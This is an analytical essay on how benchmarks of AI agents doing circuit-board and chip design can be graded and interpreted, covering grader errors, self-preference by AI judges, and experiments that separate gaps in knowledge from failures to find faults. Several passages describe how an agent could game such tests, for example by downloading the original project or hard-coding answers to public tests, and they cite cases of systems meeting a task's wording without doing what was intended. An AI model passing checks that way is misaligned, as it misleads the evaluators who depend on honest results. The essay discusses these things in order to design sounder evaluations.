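Suppose an agent powers the sensor board with an adjustable regulator, whose output depends on two resistors:

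V = V_ref × (1 + R₁/R₂).

With a reference voltage of 0.6 volts and resistors of 45 and 10 kilohms, V is exactly 3.3 volts. Now let the reference vary by 2% and each resistor by 5%. In the worst case, V is

0.612 × (1 + 47.25/9.5) ≈ 3.66 volts,

which is above the BME280's limit of 3.6. With 1% resistors, the highest possible value is about 3.42 volts and the sensor is safe. A simulation at the stated values gives 3.3 volts for both designs and can't tell them apart. A constraint solver rejects the first.

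Posch (2026), in *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3% on *EEBench*, give or take 10 points, about level with Claude Opus 5. This score isn't comparable with the 4.58% on *EDA Bench* because the tasks, models and graders all differ. Posch also points out that most boards need review by several engineers and strict testing before a production run, even if an AI model can produce a quick prototype.

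Atopile's developers have no obvious reason to favour one AI model over another, but they benefit from a test that makes their tool look useful. The agent and the grader can also share a mistake. If atopile's description of a sensor gives the wrong voltage limit, the agent will design to that limit and the grader will approve the result. A grader with its own data on the parts could catch the error. *EDA Bench* has less of this problem in one way, since atopile's developers didn't write KiCad or the simulator, but its agents can run the same simulator, ERC and DRC that the benchmark uses for grading.

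Google researchers have tried to grade cost and quality as well as correctness. *PLE* (Han, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) presents Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a set of 85 tasks in electrical, mechanical, civil and structural engineering. Most concern buildings and infrastructure, such as choosing cables for 32 electrical circuits or routing pipes and cable trays above 128 equipment cabinets. For each task, an agent must work from a folder of files, 61 on average, some of which are out of date or irrelevant.

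For 41 of the tasks, practising engineers wrote the briefs and AI agents built the files and graders, which experts then checked. Most of these tasks use the formula

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′.

Here p is the share of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if it meets every hard constraint, meaning those on safety and feasibility, and 0 otherwise. O′ measures how good the design is. If the goal is low cost, the grader first divides the lowest cost that any acceptable design could have by the cost of the agent's design. Call this ratio O. Then

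O′ = (O − O_naive) / (1 − O_naive),

where O_naive is the same ratio for an acceptable design that nobody has tried to improve. The grader keeps O′ between 0 and 1.

Say the lowest possible cost of a cable layout is $80,000, an ordinary layout costs $120,000 and the agent's costs $100,000. Then O is 0.8, O_naive is 0.67 and O′ is 0.4. If the design meets all 30 constraints, its score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64. If one cable is too thin to be safe, G becomes 0 and the score falls to 0.4 × 29/30, or about 0.39.

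The score falls sharply, but the unsafe layout still gets nearly as much as the ordinary safe one, which scores 0.40. An engineer would accept only the ordinary one. Such close scores are reasonable for tracking gradual progress but misleading as a measure of usable work. Some of the benchmark's other graders are stricter. In the pipe-routing tasks, a design scores zero if a pipe collides with another object.

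The best combination, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness, scored 50.6% over all 85 tasks and 48.0% on these 41. On average its designs met 91% of their constraints, but only 41.3% of the items it delivered met every hard constraint. Since 0.4 × 91% is about 36%, roughly three quarters of its marks on these tasks came from p, which adds to the score even when a design is unsafe or can't be built.

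The other 44 tasks have no simulation or cost formula. Engineers wrote 941 yes-or-no criteria for these tasks, such as whether a memo gives a particular corrected subtotal, and Claude Opus 5.5 judges whether each document meets them. A criterion with an exact number leaves the judge little room for opinion. When Han and colleagues ran the judge again, it gave the same verdict 98.7% of the time. Two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon, agreed with it on about 96% of the criteria.

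Claude was both the judge and one of the models being tested, so Han and colleagues checked whether judges favoured their own models. Replacing Claude with Gemini as the judge raised Gemini's score on the 44 tasks by 3.6 points and Claude's by 1.3. The 2.3-point difference combines any bias each judge has toward its own model. Averaged over all 85 tasks, it comes to about 1.2 points. Claude led the runner-up, GPT-6 Astra, by 2.3 points, so a bias of this size wouldn't reverse their order, though it could account for up to about half of the gap.

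AI judges can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may misread a drawing or a table in the same way. Control submissions would help here too, since an engineer could plant known errors in some memos and count how many each judge missed.

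## What a pass shows about the model

Even if the grader is right and the submitted board works, the agent may have found the finished design on the web or changed its own circuit repeatedly until the tests stopped failing. A customer who only needs a board may not care, but anyone measuring what the model knows has to ask whether the knowledge was in the model and whether the model understood what it delivered.

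### With the web and without it

*EDA Bench* tested models with and without web search. With web search, GPT-5.5 produced readable KiCad projects for between 11 and 35 of the 35 tasks, depending on its reasoning effort. *EDA Bench* also ran all 35 tasks six times without web search, three times with GPT-5.5 and three times with GPT-5.4 or its smaller version. None of those 210 attempts produced a readable project, including those by GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which had produced readable projects for all 35 tasks with web search.

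The comparison doesn't show that the model knows nothing about circuit boards and takes everything from the web. A readable project doesn't have to work, so an agent that knew nothing about the circuit could still produce one if it could write KiCad's file format and submitted a guess. Whatever stopped these agents therefore probably did so before their knowledge of electronics could make a difference. One common obstacle also seems a more likely explanation for a result of zero out of 210 than 210 separate gaps in knowledge.

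The designers call these calibration runs and say they don't measure closed-book ability in general. They conclude that the standard prompts and harnesses rely on agents finding public sources. A prompt that leaves the agent to find a board's details online is a reasonable task only if the agent has web access. A fair closed-book test would need prompts that specify each board completely, and probably a local copy of KiCad's documentation.

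A pass with the web would be ambiguous too. The original boards are public and the grader gives them full marks, so an agent could download the original project, save it in the right folder and pass without designing anything. Say an agent finds a usable copy for a share f of the tasks, passes all of those, and succeeds on a share d of the boards it designs itself. Its pass rate is

p = f + (1 − f)d.

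An agent could reach a 40% pass rate by correctly designing 40% of the boards itself, or by copying a third of them and getting only 10% of the rest right. The best real score was 4.58%, so successful copying must have been rare, but a more capable agent might be better at it. Outsiders can check for copying by comparing the published submissions with the originals, but they may not be able to see which web pages the agents opened, because the benchmark's designers let runs leave out the raw transcripts to save storage.

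### Whether looking it up counts as knowing

Looking up a voltage limit in a datasheet is very different from downloading a finished board. Relying on memory for the limit would be bad practice, because manufacturers revise parts, and two parts with nearly the same name can have different limits. A model's training data also lacks parts released after training ended.

Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, treat memory, databases and the internet as equally good ways of having information. But they count access to information as only the lowest of three levels of understanding. Above it come the ability to explain and the ability to infer what would happen if things were different. For the sensor board, questions at the three levels might be:

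- What is the highest supply voltage the BME280 accepts?
- Why do the pull-up resistors connect to 3.3 volts and not to 5?
- What would happen if the microcontroller ran on 5 volts?

An agent with the datasheet open can answer the first question by finding the right line. The third is harder to look up, because the sensor's datasheet doesn't cover the microcontroller. The agent has to work out that the microcontroller might never register a high signal from the sensor.

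Lookup arguably shouldn't count as knowledge, because people need to know a good deal before they can look anything up. A designer who has never heard of pull-up resistors won't search for the right value. An agent that consults documents only when a check fails may miss faults that no check catches, such as a warm regulator next to a temperature sensor. Many datasheets also include an example circuit, and if an agent copies it, the manufacturer has done part of the design.

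The sensible dividing line is probably how much of the design the document settles. A voltage limit settles very little, an example circuit settles one corner of the board, and a downloaded project settles everything. A benchmark can control this by restricting what the agent may read:

| Condition | What the agent may use | What a working sensor board would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
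| Closed-book | The specification and design tools | The model can design the board from what it remembers | Whether it remembered a whole board from its training |
| Datasheet-only | The same, plus datasheets for a large library of parts | The agent can find the facts and apply them | How much it took from example circuits |
| Open-web | Anything public | The agent can deliver a board under ordinary working conditions | Whether it designed the board or found it |

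Closed-book conditions don't rule out copying, because a public board's design may have been in the training data, so new boards are much better than famous ones for this test.

Running the same agent on the same tasks under all three conditions would reveal more than running it under any one. Suppose it passes 10% closed-book, 50% with datasheets and 70% with the open web. The first 40-point gain would then come from the facts about parts or the example circuits in the datasheets. The other 20 points could come from design advice or finished boards on the web. To find out which, the experimenters could block the original projects and leave the rest of the web open. If the score fell back to 50%, those 20 points had come mostly from finished boards.

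The board-design benchmark by Qiu and colleagues is close to the datasheet-only condition because it supplies component data in a structured form. The best model tested got only 8% of complete designs right, so missing component data was not the main obstacle for that model.

### Passing without reading the circuit

An agent that has all the facts it needs may still deliver a working product without understanding it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to design tasks that rule this out in *HWRE-BENCH*, a benchmark for hardware reverse engineering. Most hardware benchmarks go from a specification to a design, but this one starts with a finished chip design, usually given as a layout or a netlist without its original internal names. The agent must understand the chip's function well enough to test it, repair it or write software for it.

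In such tasks, a correct netlist already behaves exactly like the chip on every clock cycle. If the task were to write RTL that matches the chip, an agent could copy the netlist into a new file and pass without knowing whether the chip was a calculator or a clock. Zhou and colleagues therefore require every task to give zero to a control submission that just copies the netlist, except when the whole task is to recover the netlist from a layout. Control submissions that are empty or that hard-code the answers to the public tests must also score zero.

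They give an example of a task their rule would reject. Claude Opus 5.5 received only the layout of a small accelerator with about 1,900 gates. In under ten minutes it extracted a netlist, fixed a mistake in its own extraction, and wrote RTL that matched the original on more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The agent does seem to have worked out what the main parts of the circuit did, but the match isn't evidence of that, because a copied netlist would have matched just as well.

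A better task requires something the netlist doesn't contain. For example, the agent might receive the layouts of 8-, 16- and 32-bit versions of a circuit and have to write RTL that also works for 24 bits. Copying any of the three would fail. Zhou and colleagues plan tasks of this kind but had not built them for their pilot study. The pilot required test programs, a driver and a repaired netlist. A copied netlist trivially fails at all of these, so the pilot did not test the rule on tasks where copying might otherwise succeed.

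The pilot's most interesting result came from a change of wording. GPT-6.1-sol had to audit a 2,072-cell circuit that connects two controllers to three devices. It received a specification and a netlist with eight planted defects, and had to write a testbench that accepted the correct design and rejected every defective one. It also had to write a separate demonstration of each defect.

| | Earlier wording | Later wording |
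|---|---|---|
| Length of instructions | 1,980 words | 278 words, with the specification in a separate file |
| Tool calls spent analysing the circuit's structure | 33% | 2% |
| Times a typical run opened the netlist (median) | 16 | 5 |
| Runs that passed | 6 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

With the later wording, the agent mostly wrote a model of the correct circuit from the specification and compared it with the netlist in simulation. This is not very surprising, because the new instructions described the circuit as a black box and explicitly called for such a model. Several things changed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered. The percentages are also rough, because Zhou and colleagues used simple rules to sort the tool calls by the text of each command and hadn't yet compared the results with human judgement.

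Zhou and colleagues describe the two pass rates as indistinguishable, which is true, but 14 runs are too few to rule out a large difference. A 95% interval for the change in the pass rate goes from a fall of about 49 percentage points to a rise of about 35. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, the five runs with the new wording would have differed significantly from the earlier six passes out of nine only if all five had failed (p ≈ 0.03). Even a single pass would have raised the p-value to about 0.27. If the new wording had cut the true pass rate from 67% to 30%, five runs would still produce three or more passes about one time in six.

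The pass rates also leave out runs that the model provider's safety filter stopped. The filter stopped two of the seven runs with the later wording and none of the ten with the earlier wording. If both stopped runs would otherwise have failed, the pass rate with the later wording would be three out of seven.

So the pilot can't show that reading the circuit makes no difference to success. But three passes with so little analysis of the netlist are enough to show something more important, that an agent can pass this audit largely without studying the circuit's structure. In another pilot task, on a different design, the agent had only a compiled simulation that it couldn't read, and it passed in 5 of 14 runs.

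Writing a correct model from a specification still takes a good grasp of what the circuit is supposed to do, and human verification engineers often work this way. But the pass doesn't show that the agent knows how this particular circuit does it. That could be acceptable to someone hiring a tester, but anyone who wants the agent to modify the circuit afterwards should want more evidence.

### A circuit that nobody designed

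Hardware that works without anyone understanding it is much older than language models. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, whose cells change their functions and connections when a computer loads a new string of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by setting its output high for one and low for the other, using up to 100 cells and no clock. Many people thought this was impossible because each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, while the tones repeat only every 1 and 0.1 milliseconds.

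Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played the tones, and scored the difference between the average output voltages. It then made the next 50 from the better strings, recombining some and making a few random changes. After 5,000 rounds, or about 250,000 trials, the best circuit appeared to do the job perfectly. The process took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

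Only 32 of the cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit got worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. Thompson suggested that they might be acting through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but hadn't established either. Later analysis explained much of the circuit, but not fully how it measured time. Neither a simulation of it nor a copy built from separate chips ever worked.

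Other evolved circuits were just as puzzling. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes two researchers, Bird and Layzell, who evolved oscillators and found it hard to explain how they worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones could change the frequency by as much as 30%. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases from across machine learning in which a system's solution surprised the researchers, sometimes because it met the wording of a task without doing what they wanted.

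Thompson's circuit is a problem for the strongest claim about what a pass shows, which is de Jong and De Haro's (2025) claim in *Technological Understanding* that successful design "always demonstrates technological understanding". They also hold that a designer must be able to reason about how a change in the object's structure would change its behaviour. No person could do that for the tone circuit, and neither could the evolutionary program. Thompson did understand how to set up the search, but that is different from understanding the circuit it produced. An earlier attempt had failed because its scoring only checked whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements.

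De Jong and De Haro could reply that evolution doesn't count as design in their sense. That is reasonable, but then a working product isn't enough to show that an agent designed it, because an agent can also get there by trial and error. If each blind change has one chance in 1,000 of producing a circuit that passes, then 1,000 changes will produce at least one pass with a probability of

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

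A language-model agent usually needs far fewer attempts than Thompson's program, so the comparison is limited. Still, a pass on the first try is better evidence of understanding than a pass after hundreds of simulations, and a benchmark that records only the final result doesn't distinguish between the two.

### If it keeps working

A good reply to all of this is that people also judge human engineers by what they can do, without examining how their brains work. If an agent reliably designs working boards of many new kinds, it is hard to say what else it would need in order to understand them. Barman and colleagues defend roughly this view. They define understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks and see no reason for it to require the same inner workings as a human brain.

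*Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) warns sceptics against replacing a test of machine understanding with a harder one whenever machines pass it, as researchers have repeatedly done with tasks such as chess. A sceptic who does this after every pass is making a claim that no evidence could count against.

Thompson's experiment supports the reply. The circuit looked perfect in the test it had evolved for, but a broader test quickly revealed its weaknesses. It worked over the 10-degree temperature range in which it had evolved and became unsteady outside that range. When Thompson loaded it onto a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. To fix this, Thompson proposed evolving circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only a design that worked on all of them would score well.

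The same approach also guards against copying. If a benchmark takes a public adapter board and changes the supply from 5 volts to 12, adds a channel and moves a connector, the downloaded original will fail. An agent that passes many such variations must be able to adapt a design, whatever it found on the web. For most practical purposes, this is what people mean when they say an engineer understands a circuit.

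Some of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Stuart's *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* distinguishes pragmatic understanding, which is roughly the ability to do something, from explanatory understanding. Reliable success on varied tasks is direct evidence of pragmatic understanding. Engineers disagree about whether they need the explanatory kind. Jason Lohn, who used evolutionary algorithms to design antennas at NASA, told Salon that some engineers are content with a black box as long as it works, while others want to know what is inside.

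The second school has a practical point, because no test covers every condition. Most of the accepted chip designs that Wang and colleagues retested failed on at least one new sequence. Someone who understands a design can often predict which untested conditions will make it fail.

Benchmarks could test for this directly by asking the agent to make predictions. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, propose that a machine understands a theory if it can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without an exact calculation and use them in a new context. For the sensor board, a benchmark could take the simulator away after the agent submits its design and ask, for example, what would happen if somebody replaced the 4.7-kilohm pull-up resistors with 47-kilohm ones.

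A pull-up resistor R has to recharge the wire after each low signal. With a wire capacitance of C, the voltage takes about

t = 0.85RC

to rise from 30% to 70% of the supply. At 100 picofarads, that is 0.4 microseconds with the original resistors and 4 microseconds with the new ones. The I²C standard allows 1 microsecond at its basic speed, so the sensor would probably stop communicating properly. An agent that understands its board should say that the signal will rise too slowly, even if it doesn't calculate the exact time. The grader can then simulate the change and see whether the agent was right.

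## What a failure shows about the model

A failed design is weak evidence that the model lacked knowledge, because the same fault can have several causes. Suppose an agent connects the sensor board's pull-up resistors to 3.3 volts but runs the microcontroller on 5. The microcontroller needs 3.5 volts to register a high signal, so no readings arrive. The agent could have made this mistake in many ways:

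- The model didn't know that a chip judges a high signal against its own supply voltage.
- It knew the rule but took the wrong number from the microcontroller's datasheet.
- It decided early on to run everything at 3.3 volts and had lost track of that by the time it wired the microcontroller.
- It meant to use the 3.3-volt supply but typed the wrong net name.
- It saw that no readings arrived and spent its time rewriting the program, which was fine.
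- It found the fault but reached its step limit before fixing it.

All six cases produce the same board, and only the first is clearly a gap in the model's knowledge of electronics. A list of faults like *EDA Bench*'s, which includes unconnected pads and wrongly wired pins, doesn't show which case occurred. The original mistake may also come well before the visible one. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) points out that a single wrong step can cause errors throughout the rest of a run.

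Some failures aren't caused by the agent. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) traces three failed circuits to contradictions between the specification and the test. In one case, the test requires a signal missing from the specification, so no design that follows the specification can pass. In the reverse-engineering pilot by Zhou and colleagues, safety filters stopped 7 of one agent's 44 audit runs, and technical faults spoiled another 27% of all runs. Counting these runs as failures would have made the agents look much less capable.

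### Sorting failures by type

The simplest way to analyse failures is to sort them into categories. Tsai, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *HSCO-Bench*, did this for a whole-product task that combines software and hardware. Each of its ten tasks starts with a C program, such as a small image classifier. The agent must find the slow part, design an accelerator for it, connect the accelerator to a system-on-chip, and change the program to use it. The evaluators load the result onto a real reprogrammable chip and check that the program's output is still correct, within a tolerance. They also measure

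speedup = processor cycles before / processor cycles after.

| Model | Successes (of 10) | Average speedup | Best speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 2.32× | 9.69× |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 | 1.92× | 16.22× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0 | 1.00× | none |

The averages are geometric means that count each failure as a speedup of 1. These models date from early 2026, so their scores don't show what current agents can do.

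GPT-5.4's design for an autoencoder program counted as a success, but it added no hardware and made the program no faster. The same is true of the only successes by Gemini and MiniMax. Five of Opus 4.6's designs and three of GPT-5.4's made their programs at least three times as fast. The largest design took up only another 24% of the chip, and nearly all working designs had just one kind of accelerator.

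Tsai and colleagues sort the failures into four categories: hardware that doesn't compile, software that doesn't compile, hardware that behaves wrongly in simulation, and software that hangs or gives wrong numbers. The models failed in different ways. MiniMax left out the standard connections to the rest of the system. Gemini often wrote tests that didn't match its own accelerator. Kimi didn't follow the templates and tried to build several accelerators at once. GPT-5.4 had trouble moving data between memory and the accelerator, and sometimes called software libraries the system lacked. Opus 4.6 mostly failed late, with programs that hung or gave wrong numbers.

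These categories show where a failure appeared, which is only a clue to its cause. GPT-5.4's missing libraries look like a gap in knowledge, but the task's instructions specify that the program runs without an operating system, so the model may have lost track of a constraint it had read. Kimi's designs failed with many syntax errors, but Tsai and colleagues attribute the errors to its overambitious plans. A failure's category also depends on how far the design got. Opus 4.6's late failures don't show that it was worse than MiniMax at getting the numbers right, because MiniMax's designs rarely got far enough to produce any.

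Finer categories of error can show more about the model. *PDAGENT-BENCH* breaks down 52 wrong answers that GPT-5.5 gave to 90 scripting questions about Innovus, a commercial tool for chip layout. In 48 of them, the model chose the right commands but got an option, a value or a step wrong. It evidently knew roughly how to do the job, and might have got many of the scripts right with a page from the manual. But the largest category, with 33 answers, mixes wrong option names with missing steps, and a model could omit a step because it didn't know about it or because it lost track of the procedure.

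People also disagree about which category a failure belongs in. Wang and colleagues had two people label 36 test records from the small faulty design they built for *AIChipBench*, their accelerator benchmark. The two agreed on 28 records, a score of only 0.46 after correcting for chance. That design has fewer than 150 lines and one known fault, so labels for a full-size design, whose faults nobody knows in advance, are unlikely to be more reliable.

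### Reading the record of a run

A transcript shows what the agent tried, which the finished design can't. Snorkel AI's *Cua-Bench* examines transcripts from 25 KiCad tasks written by practising electrical engineers. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in nearly every run, already an old model when Snorkel published the results in 2026. It operated KiCad by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. It had 150 steps per task, and the engineers had aimed for tasks they could finish in about 50.

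Four runs passed, 16 reached the step limit, and five ended with the agent declaring a faulty schematic finished. In each run that passed, the agent changed one component in an existing schematic. It completed none of the 16 tasks that involved drawing a schematic from scratch.

Snorkel AI then listed the errors in every transcript and grouped them by root cause. Planning accounted for 40% of the mentions, perception for 22%, inefficient navigation for 19%, gaps in domain knowledge for 11% and the tools for 8%. The agent opened the wrong editor, zoomed in and out to find parts it had lost, and took ten steps for a placement that an engineer would make in three. All 16 unfinished schematics were missing wires.

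The share of failures caused by electronic mistakes, 11%, depends on the harness as well as on what the model knows. An agent that spends its steps looking for the right window has few chances to choose a wrong resistor. If the harness had let it edit the schematic as text, it might have got further and made more electronic mistakes, and the 11% would have risen with no change in what the model knew.

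Snorkel's evidence that the step limit wasn't the bottleneck is also thin. It gave two unfinished runs 500 steps, and both failed. If half of the unfinished runs would have succeeded with more steps, two runs chosen at random would still both fail a quarter of the time. Snorkel describes the failures as ones that better training could fix, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells AI data services. The conclusion may be right, but reading transcripts isn't enough to establish it.

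One of the failures Snorkel describes may reflect an error in the answer key rather than a fact the agent didn't know. The agent calculated a resistor value for the LT3010 voltage regulator using a reference voltage of 1.24 volts, and Snorkel gives the correct voltage as 0.808. The manufacturer specifies about 1.275 volts, which is much closer to the agent's figure. In another run, the agent failed the grader's check because it entered a resistance as "2.80kOhm" instead of the expected "2.8k".

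Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object more generally that someone reading a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened along the way. They cite an earlier study in which agents often failed to check their work even in successful runs. Snorkel doesn't report whether its four successful runs shared the habits it blames for the failures.

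AI models can read far more transcripts than people can, but they aren't necessarily good at it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found that models did better than random guessing at picking out the decisive mistake but struggled to find it in long logs. Newer models may do better, but the same objection about causes still applies.

### Changing one condition and running again

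An experimenter can test an explanation for a failure by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the agent then succeeds. *CausalFlow* (2026) tries several replacements for a step, rerunning everything after it each time, and attributes the failure to that step if any replacement leads to success.

This rule can blame an innocent step when the rerun involves chance. If an agent would succeed 20% of the time from a given point anyway, five reruns will include at least one success with a probability of

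1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

The experimenter therefore also needs reruns in which nothing changes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for this control and show that even a run restored from a saved state can differ from the original. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies of each state behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files were correct but didn't record the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position as well removed every difference.

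*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds new tasks with the same suspected trigger instead of changing the original run. For example, an agent that computed a result but never saved the file gets at least three other tasks that end with saving a file. The paper calls the error a habit of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of the new tasks, and specific to the original task if it never recurs. The agent attempts each new task three times, and the error counts as recurring in that task if it appears in any attempt. With three new tasks, an error that occurs in only 30% of attempts would therefore count as a habit about 73% of the time. This method is good at finding mistakes that an agent repeats, but it doesn't show how to fix them.

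The best experiment of this kind on hardware is the feedback study by Wang and colleagues. It uses accelerator tasks from *AIChipBench*, in which a wrong stored number can leave the output correct for a while. The researchers changed only what the agent learned when a public test failed:

- With output-only feedback, it learned which outputs were wrong.
- With coarse feedback, it also learned that some stored number was wrong, but not which one.
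- With full feedback, it learned the location of the first wrong stored number, its value and the correct value.

Four agents attempted 32 versions of each of three tasks under all three conditions, for a total of 1,152 attempts. The limits on time, tool calls and output were the same, and so were the final tests. The table gives the number of accepted designs out of 32, in the order output-only, coarse, full.

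| Agent | Small model, one step | Small model, eight steps | Qwen3.5-0.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 5.6 | 12, 16, 24 | 7, 12, 22 | 16, 22, 29 |
| Astra 6 | 17, 20, 28 | 7, 10, 22 | 13, 21, 24 |
| Opus 5.5 | 18, 19, 26 | 10, 14, 24 | 10, 15, 23 |
| Fable 5.1 | 15, 22, 25 | 9, 17, 23 | 10, 20, 25 |

Full feedback raised the share of acceptable designs by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points over output-only feedback, and none of the 12 gains is likely to be due to chance. In 384 attempts per condition, the agents produced 144 acceptable designs with output-only feedback, 208 with coarse feedback and 295 with full feedback. They spent about the same total time in each condition, roughly 1,930 hours.

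The agents failed 240 times with output-only feedback, but the same agents failed only 89 times on the same tasks with full feedback. In most of the cases that account for the difference, the agents must have known enough to build an acceptable design but couldn't find out where theirs went wrong. The 240 failures alone could therefore have made the agents seem to know less about building this hardware than they did.

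Full feedback gives away part of the answer because it includes the correct number, but it doesn't show how to change the RTL. In the small faulty design, it shows that the cache holds too many entries, and the agent still has to work out why. Sol 5.6 made the same correct one-line repair to this design with full feedback and with output-only feedback. It evidently knew the remedy and could trace the fault through a short program, but tracing one through thousands of lines is much harder.

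Coarse feedback helps separate noticing that a fault exists from locating it. Of the 151 extra designs, 64 came from learning that a stored number was wrong and 87 from learning which one. Agents seem to have had more trouble repairing faults than finding them. Among attempts with a fault in the stored numbers, agents found the fault in 84% and repaired it in 51% with coarse feedback, compared with 91% and 74% with full feedback. Perhaps precise feedback also makes it easier to check each attempted repair. These percentages are less reliable than the main result because they cover only the attempts that happened to contain such a fault.

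More information doesn't always help a model. Wang and colleagues point out that when *ChipBench* gave models waveforms, which are recordings of a circuit's signals over time, 8 models did better and 13 did worse. Models can probably use a pointer to one wrong number more easily than a full recording of the signals.

Of the 89 failures that remained with full feedback, 43 ended at a limit on time, tool calls or output, and in 39 of those the stored numbers either had no fault or had one that the agent had already repaired. A separate experiment suggests that some of these agents needed higher limits. With all the limits raised by half, the number of accepted designs rose from 115 to 169 out of 288 when the hardware had to be right for 16 steps. When it had to be right for only one step, the number barely changed, from 252 to 247.

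*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* varied both how much time models had and what knowledge they were given. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 18.7 percentage points more often when it received a circuit topology suited to the task, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol mainly reached a working design sooner. The weaker model apparently struggled to choose a topology, although supplying one also completes a good part of the design. General advice helped much less. A handbook raised DeepSeek's pass rate by 11.7 points after two hours, but after six hours neither it nor two other guides changed the pass rate by more than 3.3 points. An experimenter who stopped at two hours would have concluded that the model lacked knowledge, even though more time helped about as much as the handbook.

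A longer time limit helps only if the agent uses the extra time. Five combinations of model and harness gained 14 to 20 points when the time limit rose from two hours to six. But when one model ran at its lowest reasoning effort, it made its last change within the first hour of every run that was still unsuccessful after six hours.

### One board fault, five tests

The sensor board with the 5-volt microcontroller can illustrate how these experiments might fit together, though the sequence is not an established protocol and its results are invented. Two agents, A and B, each design the board 20 times, and each gets it right three times. Most of the failed boards have the same fault. The experimenter has already confirmed that the grader accepts a correct board.

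To test the knowledge in isolation, the experimenter asks the agent in a fresh session whether a microcontroller running on 5 volts can reliably read an I²C bus with pull-up resistors to 3.3 volts. Some versions of the question describe boards that do work, so an agent can't succeed by always saying no. If the agent usually gets it wrong, it probably doesn't know the rule. A right answer makes ignorance unlikely, but the question points to a problem that the agent had to notice for itself during the design.

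One test is to have the agent start the board again with the relevant fact added to its instructions, which is that a chip on an I²C bus counts a signal as high at 70% of the chip's own supply voltage. The added sentence shouldn't recommend a 3.3-volt microcontroller, because that would make the decision for the agent. If more boards work, the agent either didn't know the rule or didn't recall it when it mattered. If no more boards work, the agent may have ignored the sentence. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests whether models ignore information they are given, using 750 tasks in which a tool returns a value that contradicts what a model would probably assume.

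Some harnesses supply such facts routinely. *pcbGPT* (King, Kehrberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for drawing schematics that extracts pin behaviour, supporting parts and operating limits from datasheets. With its best model, the system got 90% of first attempts right on 20 tasks. It also checks and repairs its designs, so that figure doesn't show how much the facts contributed.

An engineer can test the later stages separately by giving the agent a verified power design, with the sensor and microcontroller both on 3.3 volts, and having it do the rest. If the board works, the agent can do the later stages, and if it fails, the agent has problems beyond the power design. The engineer has to replace the faulty schematic, because correcting only the agent's notes would leave the mistake in the design. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a software benchmark in which agents fixed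 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they inherited the results of earlier repairs.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test for chips in *CLOSER-Bench*. One task goes from a specification to RTL, another from working RTL to a layout, and a third from specification to layout for the same design. An agent that can do each half but not the whole has trouble coordinating the two. The researchers haven't yet run the full comparison, but it would be a good test of Wong's explanation of the failures on IC-Atlas.

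To test whether an agent failed because it couldn't locate the error, the experimenter returns the failed board, allows extra steps, and tells the agent only that the microcontroller never registers a high signal on its data pin. If the agent then repairs the board, it could fix the fault but hadn't been able to find it. If it can't, it may not understand what the observation means.

**Raising the budget** means giving the agent its failed board back with the same number of extra steps as in the error-location test, but no new information. If the agent now succeeds, it had run out of steps. This test is also the control for the error-location test, since both allow more work.

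| Result out of 20 | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated question answered correctly | 19 | 6 |
| New board, no help | 3 | 3 |
| New board, fact supplied | 4 | 14 |
| New board, correct power design supplied | 15 | 15 |
| Failed board, error located | 14 | 5 |
| Failed board, larger budget only | 5 | 4 |

Both agents score the same without help but need different remedies. Agent B lacks the rule, and giving it a sentence from a reference book fixes most of its boards. Agent A knows the rule but fails to apply it, and can't find the resulting fault without a pointer. Better checks during the design would help it more than another datasheet. Supplying the correct power design helps both agents equally, so that test alone would have shown where the problem began but not what caused it.

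With 20 attempts per condition, only large differences mean much. By Fisher's exact test, a count would have to reach 10 to differ significantly from 3, so agent A's rise from 3 to 4 is almost no evidence that the change helped. A failure can also have more than one cause. An agent that needs both the missing rule and more time to act on it might still fail when given only one of them. If no single change helps, the experimenter can try them in pairs, but the four kinds of help make six pairs, and each pair needs another set of runs.

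## How many tasks are needed and how quickly the scores age

Most whole-product benchmarks are small. IC-Atlas has 33 tasks and EDA Bench has 35, compared with 783 problems in CVDP and about 3,700 text items in PCB-Bench. A small set limits how much one can conclude from a score and makes the benchmark expensive to replace once agents master it.

### Why there are so few tasks

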